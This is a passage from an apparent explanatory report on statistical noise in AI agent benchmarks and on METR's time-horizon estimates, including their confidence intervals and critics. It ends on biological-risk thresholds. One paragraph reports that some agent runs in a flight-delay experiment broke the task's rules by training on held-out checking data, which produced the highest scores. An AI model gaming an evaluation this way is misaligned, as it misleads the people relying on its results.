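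Once two attempts differ by a token, everything the model writes afterwards in each attempt builds on that different token. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of attempts first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. At both settings, the attempts usually split within the first 1% of their length.

One task asked for a change to the way Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first attempt guessed the file and searched only there, then put new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

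This case shows how a trivial difference can grow, but not how often this happens. Attempts nearly always differ in wording, but many still end with the same result.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variance. For pass-or-fail tasks, this effect is limited, because a single result varies most when the chance of success is 50%. If attempts at different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 2.2 points on 500 tasks, whatever their length. The limit rises to 5.3 points on 89 tasks, and benchmarks of long tasks tend to be small. Other agent benchmarks can be much noisier than SWE-bench Verified. In *AgentSWE* (2026), four or five evaluations of the same starting agent gave standard deviations of 4.5 to 20.8 across five benchmarks, each on its own scale.

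Some of the noise comes from the machine running the test. An agent may run out of time or memory on a busy machine but finish the same task on an idle one. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated its time and memory limits in version 4.0, which reduced timeouts and errors.

Engineers can remove the rounding differences. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this but runs about 34% slower on average. It can also repeat the random choices made at higher temperatures. Repeatable runs help engineers find bugs, but they don't make a benchmark score more precise, because the evaluator gets the same lucky or unlucky run every time. Changing one word in the prompt would produce a different run. Wang similarly calls fixing the random choices brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

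Temperature zero also changes what the evaluator is measuring. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature zero in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym. These losses are far too large to be noise, so a score at temperature zero would be a poor measure of how the agent performs in normal use.

### Repeating tasks or adding new ones

Averaging several runs reduces only the noise between runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Miller gives the standard error when a model answers each of *n* items *K* times:

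$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)}$$

Here *x* is the model's chance of success on an item, so Var(*x*) measures how much the items differ in difficulty. The second term is the average variance of repeated answers to the same item, divided by *K*. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6 with one answer per item.

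The table applies this to a benchmark of 500 tasks. The last column shows what the same number of attempts would achieve if each were made on a new task.

| Total attempts | Runs of the 500 tasks | Standard error, repeating the 500 tasks | Standard error, one attempt at each new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 2,500 | 5 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
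| 5,000 | 10 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.3 points | 0 |

More runs on the 500 tasks can't bring the standard error below 1.3 points, but a single run on 2,500 tasks brings it to 1.0. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any fixed total number of attempts, spreading them over more tasks gives a smaller standard error. The error from variation between attempts depends only on the total number of attempts, and the error from the choice of tasks depends only on the number of tasks, so an evaluator should use every available task before repeating any.

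Repeating runs often reduces the standard error less for real agents than this example suggests. Figures from Bjarnason's team imply that random variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance in a single-run score for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, so averaging ten runs would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share is only about a quarter, and averaging ten runs would cut the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.9.

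These shares are rough because they are based on the standard deviation of only ten overall scores. Wang recommends calculating the variance of repeated results on each task, then averaging these variances over the tasks. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the usual estimate had about 500 times the variance of Wang's.

One of the formulas in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, the same mistake that would halve the intervals for the LeetCode problems. In the example of evenly spread difficulty, the formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points for ten runs of 500 tasks, which is half the correct figure for estimating performance on tasks of this kind in general. The intervals Mustahsan and colleagues publish for their own results are wider and fit the correct calculation. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code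 Help?* (2026) avoids the mistake by averaging the three attempts at each task and then analysing one number per task.

### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of stability next to each score. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which medical researchers and psychologists use to check whether repeated measurements agree, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

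$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The variance between tasks is *σ*_b², and the variance between attempts at the same task is *σ*_w². The ICC is 1 if an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and 0 if it has the same chance of solving each task. By convention, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and anything lower is poor.

Repeated runs help less when the ICC is high, because the ICC is the share of single-run variance that no number of runs can remove. Ten runs narrow the interval by 12% when the ICC is 0.75 and by 39% when it is 0.3.

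The ICC is less reliable as a measure of how consistent an agent is. Mustahsan's team ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. These figures imply that two attempts at the same question gave different results about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and about 19% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent, because it nearly always failed, but the team took GPT-5's higher ICC to mean that GPT-5 was. GPT-4o's ICC was low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for a model that could answer almost none of them.

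For the same reason, the paper has little support for its advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. The 95% intervals for the two scores are 1% to 12% and 28% to 60%, which is enough to show that GPT-5 is better at such questions. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 was again more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%), but its ICC was lower. A drop in consistency matters to someone building a larger system around the model, but the gain in accuracy is still real.

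Estimating the ICC takes more than a couple of attempts per question. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 after two attempts and 0.30 after 64. With few attempts, luck makes the questions seem to differ more than they do.

### How many runs a comparison needs

For two agents on the same fixed tasks, the usual power formula gives the number of runs each agent needs:

$$\text{runs per agent} = 2 \times 7.85 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

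Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs, and *δ* is the true difference to detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level. At *σ* = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 runs for the steadiest configuration in Bjarnason's experiment and 51 for the noisiest. At the median, detecting a 5-point gain takes two runs, and detecting a 10-point gain takes one.

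In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) considered a team that wants to know which agent to use for one job of its own. The job was to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. The starting program scored 71.5%. In the main experiment, three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings did the whole job 52 times.

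Nearly every run improved the program, but the pairings were hard to tell apart. Their average scores, excluding runs that broke the task's rules, ranged from 73.6% to 74.6%. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 1.07 points, more than the spread of the averages. If a team compared two agents on the same model by running each three times, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

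Detecting the widest gap between two agents would take about 39 runs of each agent on one model and about 113 on another, by the same kind of power calculation. Over about 150 runs per model, a larger model's average was 0.9 points better than a smaller one's, a difference of more than seven standard errors. But a team that ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

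These run counts are based on gaps that the experimenters chose after seeing the data, which they acknowledge makes the numbers look better than they should. The 113 runs would detect a gap of 0.4 points. A team that wouldn't change agents over a gap that small has no reason to pay for that many runs.

### Solved once or solved every time

A user who can check the results may be happy if one attempt in five succeeds, while someone who leaves the agent unattended needs it to succeed every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all of them do. If an agent solved a task *c* times in *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

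$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The brackets count the ways to choose *k* attempts. If an agent solved a task in 4 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose two runs. Both failed in 15 of them and both succeeded in 6, so pass@2 is 67% and pass^2 is 13%.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had had the same chance of solving every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. If it had always solved some tasks and never the rest, both would have been 34.4%. The actual results were between these extremes. The agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed many tasks, but there was a substantial group that it solved in some runs and failed in others.

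An average pass rate can hide the tasks that an agent passes only some of the time. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases (16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user). The agent passed the automatic checks in 72.5% of attempts, but it passed all five times in only 15 cases and at least once in 31. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 every time.

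As *k* grows, pass@k keeps rising and pass^k keeps falling, so neither is really a bound on performance, although Bjarnason and colleagues describe them as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound. The two metrics are useful for different practical questions, so anyone rating certainty has to state which metric they mean and for what *k*.

Pass@k is also useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. In the flight experiment, the agents had a second set of labelled flights for checking their work. Picking whichever of three attempts scored best on that set raised the median final score by 0.8 points, about as much as using the larger model did. Three runs were still far too few to rank the agents.

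Runs that broke the task's rules have to be excluded before picking the best one. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules, for instance by training on the flights reserved for checking. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 82.9% to 77.0% but hardly changes the averages.

### These tasks, or such work in general

Evidence from repeated runs can deserve a high rating for one claim and a lower one for another. For example, over ten runs in each scaffold at the recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview scored 3.0 points higher in R2E-Gym, which was used in its training, than in nano-agent. The claim being rated is that it does better in R2E-Gym, so the threshold is a difference of zero. The rows for single runs assume that one run in each scaffold showed the same gap, and the rows for such tasks in general assume a correlation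 of 0.5 between the two scaffolds' success rates on individual tasks.

| Claim | Runs each | 95% interval for the gap | Illustrative rating for imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on these 500 tasks | 10 | 1.9 to 4.1 | No deduction |
| Better on these 500 tasks | 1 | −0.5 to 6.5 | Down one level |
| Better on such tasks in general | 10 | −0.5 to 6.5 | Down one level |
| Better on such tasks in general | 1 | −1.8 to 7.8 | Down one level |

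The ten runs let the claim about these tasks keep a rating level it would otherwise lose. They also narrow the interval for the claim about such tasks in general, but not enough to change its rating. If the correlation were 0.8, that interval would be 0.6 to 5.4, and the general claim would keep its rating too. Readers can't work that out from the average scores, so evaluators need to publish the results for each task.

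Repeated runs support a general claim better when the agents being compared are similar. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and found that the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from the answers. With two agents that similar, 36 runs each on SWE-bench Verified would reliably detect a general difference of about 1.4 points, not much worse than the 1 point detectable on the fixed tasks. If the agents' strengths differ more, with evenly spread task difficulty and a correlation of 0.5, the same 36 runs would detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more.

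Sometimes the narrower claim, about the tested scenarios only, is the right one. Podivilov's team runs its 16 scenarios every night to check whether a change has damaged its own agent, so the scenarios can stay fixed and the team needs a score that varies little between runs. Across five repeats, the overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, which the team takes as a sign that a small benchmark can be stable. The repeats show stability for those scenarios but don't measure how much the score would change with 16 different ones.

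Readers usually use leaderboards to judge how agents would compare on tasks beyond those in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and at least five attempts per task, and Wang criticises the benchmark's creators for basing their intervals only on the noise between runs. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set, and finds that 24 of the 25 gaps between agents in adjacent ranks could easily be noise. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

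The flight experiment has only one task, so its 312 runs can't support any claim about coding work in general, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka acknowledge. The scores so far come from flights in 2006, the same year as the data the agents used to check their work. When the programs were tested on flights from 2007, they kept only a third of their improvement, and the spread of the six pairings' averages shrank from 0.95 points to 0.21. In GRADE's terms this is indirectness. More runs on the 2006 flights would have made the 2006 scores more precise without showing how well the programs work on later flights.

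### What repetition costs

The two smaller models in Bjarnason's experiment used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for 80 runs of the benchmark, or about 44 hours per run. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gain of one agent over another would take about 790 hours, and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 3,150. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the computing time, whether the extra precision comes from more runs or more questions.

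For a general claim, the first few repeat runs help most. In Miller's example, the second run removes a third of the original variance and the tenth removes less than 1%. Some benchmarks already use close to a sensible number of runs. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that a recent benchmark of long coding tasks, also called DeepSWE, uses four attempts per task, and that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five. After that, new tasks help more than further runs, but somebody has to write and check them, while another run needs only computing time.

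Repeating runs can be cheap when the job is small. In the flight experiment, one run on the cheaper models cost between $0.45 and $1.34 at list prices. Separating pi from OpenCode on the smaller GLM model would take 113 runs of each and cost about $116 in total. On the larger GLM model, separating pi from Hermes, the pair with the widest gap, would take 39 runs of each and cost about $750. A team that only needs a good program can skip ranking the agents and keep the best of three attempts, which costs roughly $2 on the cheaper models.

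## METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, rates AI models mainly by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it estimates that a model would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. A model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 2 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks in software and research. By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, including many of the long ones, and the estimates for those models had become very imprecise.

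### From human times to a curve

METR measures how long tasks take by paying people to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, often because nobody attempted or completed it, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite.

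An AI agent then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the task's length *t*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S when *t* is on a logarithmic scale. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls off, because each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2 to the power *β*. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

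The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These estimates imply a *β* of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts a success rate of 60% on 6-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

A curve this flat makes the horizon hard to locate. Near the 50% point, the success rate changes by only 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If METR had to estimate the horizon from only 31 long tasks, the success rate would have a standard error of about 9 points, which corresponds to almost a doubling of the horizon. With 5 tasks, the standard error would be about 22 points, which corresponds to more than a factor of four in the horizon. METR's actual estimate is more precise because shorter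 tasks also help to fit the curve, but only if the curve has the right shape.

### The bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its data with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some families may appear more than once and others not at all. Within each chosen family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws attempts. It then fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the confidence interval.

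METR draws whole families to keep related tasks together, for the same reason that Qiu resampled whole templates of mathematics questions. The tasks change with each repetition, so the interval describes how the model would do on similar tasks in general, not just METR's.

The attempts contribute less to the uncertainty than the tasks do. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been only about 60% if the attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right. Running an agent another six times on the same task therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty.

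### Running out of long tasks

For most models up to 2025, METR's intervals ran from roughly half the estimate to roughly double it. In December 2025, METR published a much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it passes, but few of its tasks were long enough for Opus 4.5 to fail that often. When a model passes nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but put only a weak upper limit on it. Some bootstrap samples happen to leave out the long tasks that the model failed, which makes the fitted horizon very high. If all of a model's failures were in 3 of 79 task families, about 5% of the samples would include none of those families. These very high estimates are why the upper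 end of the interval grows faster than the lower end.

In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Original suite: estimate (95% interval) | Larger suite: estimate (95% interval) | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
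| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | 4.1, then 4.3 |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 3.4, then 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 4.1, then 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 11, then 4.3 |
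| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | – | 14.5 h (6 to 98 h) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | – | 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | 6.5 |

The additional long tasks made a large difference for Opus 4.5 and almost none for GPT-4 or GPT-5. The upper end of the error bar for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had already said it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours, and the new upper end of about 12 hours is consistent with that.

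The new estimates were generally inside the old intervals, but this is a weak test because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. METR also warns that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, to just below its old interval, and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Estimates can also change when the same tasks are rerun. When METR ran the original tasks with new testing software, the estimated horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o.

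The improvement lasted only weeks. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's interval for it was wider than the original one for Opus 4.5. The suite's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more were too few to estimate a horizon of about 12 hours precisely, and no task took longer than 30 hours. An upper end of 66 or 98 hours is therefore an extrapolation, because the fitted curves reach 50% there without any data at those lengths.

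### Rating the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

Suppose a developer would require an extra review for any model that can complete 8-hour tasks (a full day's work) half the time, and stricter controls for any model that can do the same with 40-hour tasks (a working week). METR doesn't use these thresholds, and no source has applied GRADE to its estimates, so the ratings here are illustrations.

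For the 8-hour threshold, the claim is that the horizon is above 8 hours on software tasks like METR's. The whole interval is above 8 hours, so a reviewer would not rate down. For the 40-hour threshold, the claim would normally be that the horizon is below 40 hours, because the estimate is 16. The interval includes 40, so the reviewer would rate down one level. Rating down two levels would also be defensible, because METR published 16 hours as a minimum. If the best single figure could be well above 16, "below 40 hours" may not be the right claim to rate.

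The ratio in the table is smaller for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, but the narrower interval seems a poor reason to have more confidence in Mythos Preview's horizon. The suite gained no long tasks between the two estimates, and a model that passes most of the tasks leaves fewer failures from which to estimate the curve.

When an interval clears the threshold, GRADE's second check is whether there is enough data. If the true horizon were 16 hours and the slope the same as for Opus 4.6, the model would succeed on about 60% of 8-hour tasks. To show with 80% power that this rate is above 50%, using only 8-hour tasks, METR would need about 190 of them. It has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and measured human times for only 5 of those. (These are not the same 5 as the tasks of 16 hours or more.) Most of the support for the 8-hour claim therefore comes from shorter tasks, through the fitted curve.

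Read strictly, Core GRADE doesn't call for a deduction here, because its check on the amount of data applies to effects that look implausibly large, and a horizon of 16 hours is plausible a few months after one of 12. But the check exists because an interval from sparse data can be misleadingly narrow, and that concern does apply here. Taking one level off even the 8-hour claim would therefore fit the purpose of the check, though a reviewer who did so should say that the deduction is for sparse data and not for crossing a threshold.

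### Errors that the interval leaves out

The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, but it assumes that the human times are exact and the logistic curve is correct. Alexander Barry examined these assumptions for METR in March 2026, mostly using Opus 4.6 as the example because it was closest to the upper end of the suite.

Barry began with a mistake that METR had just corrected. Until 3 March, METR's code penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Because strong models pass most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve fitted to their results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

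Even without the penalty, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, because the fitting method counts confident wrong predictions heavily. A single failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts as much against a curve as ten failures on tasks predicted at 50%, so a flatter curve with less confident predictions fits better. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

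Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Barry also tested the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and comparing the predictions with the actual results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and the published figures imply that it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

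Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and let the curve bend. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some older models, their estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which come from a bootstrap and so don't account for the curve having the wrong shape. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide within the range of the data. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight beyond 30 hours.

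The human times are also noisy. According to Barry's analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the tasks rated longest are likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorer among many equal models is likely to have been lucky. This would raise the estimated horizons of the best models.

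Because the noise can't be removed, Barry estimated its effect by adding more, a technique called SIMEX. Barry created 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and projected the trend backwards to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The projection is very uncertain, since adding as much noise as the data already contain could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%. Barry could not rule out a true correction of anywhere from nothing to 60%. A cruder test, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

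Leaving out the public tasks shows most clearly how much METR's estimates depend on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could have seen those tasks in training. For most models, the horizon on private tasks alone is within 5% to 10% of the full figure. For Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from leaving out a handful of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%.

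Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the gain was real and that the drop shows how much a small number of tasks can matter. This seems the most likely interpretation, because the model also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere.

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. However, most of the alternatives lower the horizon, so the errors don't cancel out. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise brings Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With two of the other curves, the result falls slightly below that interval.

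METR's task lengths ignore people who tried and failed, although a failed attempt of several hours suggests that the task takes at least that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these failures raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

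For Mythos Preview, these errors matter most at the 8-hour threshold. The lower end of its interval is 8.5 hours, so a 6% reduction would take it below 8. Several of the corrections for Opus 4.6 were much larger. They may not apply exactly to Mythos Preview, but a reviewer should at least mark the 8-hour rating as borderline.

### Critics and METR's replies

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that this result did a lot to make progress seem to be accelerating, while few readers of the chart would notice that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's own staff had urged caution about the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there were few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses.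 Cotra, who works at METR, still concluded that forecasts made in January had been much too conservative. A noisy estimate can support that conclusion if the forecast was for about 24 hours by the end of the year and the estimate reaches half of that by February.

In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, critics made a more technical criticism about the distribution of task lengths. They pointed out that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under 4 minutes added almost no information. They asked why METR had not added more long tasks.

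The arithmetic mostly supports them. In a logistic model with a known slope, the information a task gives about the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so one task with an even chance gives about as much information as 13 tasks with a 98% chance. But Barry's experiment shows that a few failures on short tasks can still move the estimate by hours. Those failures also seem to be part of the reason the fitted curve is too low for medium tasks, where it implies a success rate of only about 81% to 91%, compared with the actual 94%.

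According to a reply in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, new tasks are hard to design at scale, particularly if people have to spend many hours completing each one, and collecting even the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. Four attempts at a task that takes an expert 20 hours require 80 hours of paid work, and some of the attempts will fail.

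Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, answered other criticisms for METR in January 2026. Kwa agreed that many people overstate the precision of the estimates and stressed that the error bars should be taken literally. Kwa wrote that Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Kwa also ruled out measuring horizons at 99% reliability, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. That number is close to the 299 trials without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1%.

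According to Kwa, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. The same pairing effect occurs in question-and-answer benchmarks. If two models each have an interval of a factor of 2 either way and their errors are unrelated, the interval for the ratio of their horizons extends a factor of 2.7 either way. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces this factor to 2, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 1.5. Even with a correlation of 0.8, a model that appears 20% ahead may well be behind. Kwa likewise sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

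Readers can't work out the paired interval from METR's chart, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. But METR publishes its data and code, so an analyst could calculate the interval by drawing the same tasks for both models in each resample and recording the ratio of their estimates.

Kwa's main defence is that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon. The horizons span several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two in one of them has little effect on the slope. In the original suite, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days since 2023, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. In the larger suite, the figure is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. As an illustration, the first interval would lower by one level the claim that horizons have doubled faster than once every six months, because it includes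 doubling times longer than six months (about 183 days). The second interval would not, because it lies entirely below 183 days.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this view, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Adding 10% to the upper end of the range, 161 days, gives 177 days, which is still under six months. The remaining worry is an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, its times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and neither the bootstrap nor the reanalysis would reveal it. Kwa reports a colleague's similar concern that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of its longer tasks have no measured times.

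### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published its next round of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities relevant to automating AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

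Adding longer tasks addresses the main cause of the wide intervals, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. If a task would take a person several weeks, METR is more likely to have to estimate its length than to time several people doing it. The noise in task lengths, which the bootstrap ignores, could then become a larger share of the total error while the published intervals narrow.

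Some of the new tasks also have no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These scores are also subject to the judge noise that Messing measured. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

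## Biological risk tests and the thresholds that trigger safeguards

Anthropic adds safeguards when a model may have reached one of its thresholds for biological risk. These thresholds are real, unlike the hypothetical 8-hour and 40-hour thresholds for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with that model, defines two for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

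Neither definition contains a number, so Anthropic has to decide which test results would meet each one. It uses automated tests, panels of experts, and trials that compare people with and without a model's help. Researchers call the difference the model makes "uplift". No source has applied GRADE to these tests, so the ratings here are illustrations.

### Claude Opus 4 in 2025

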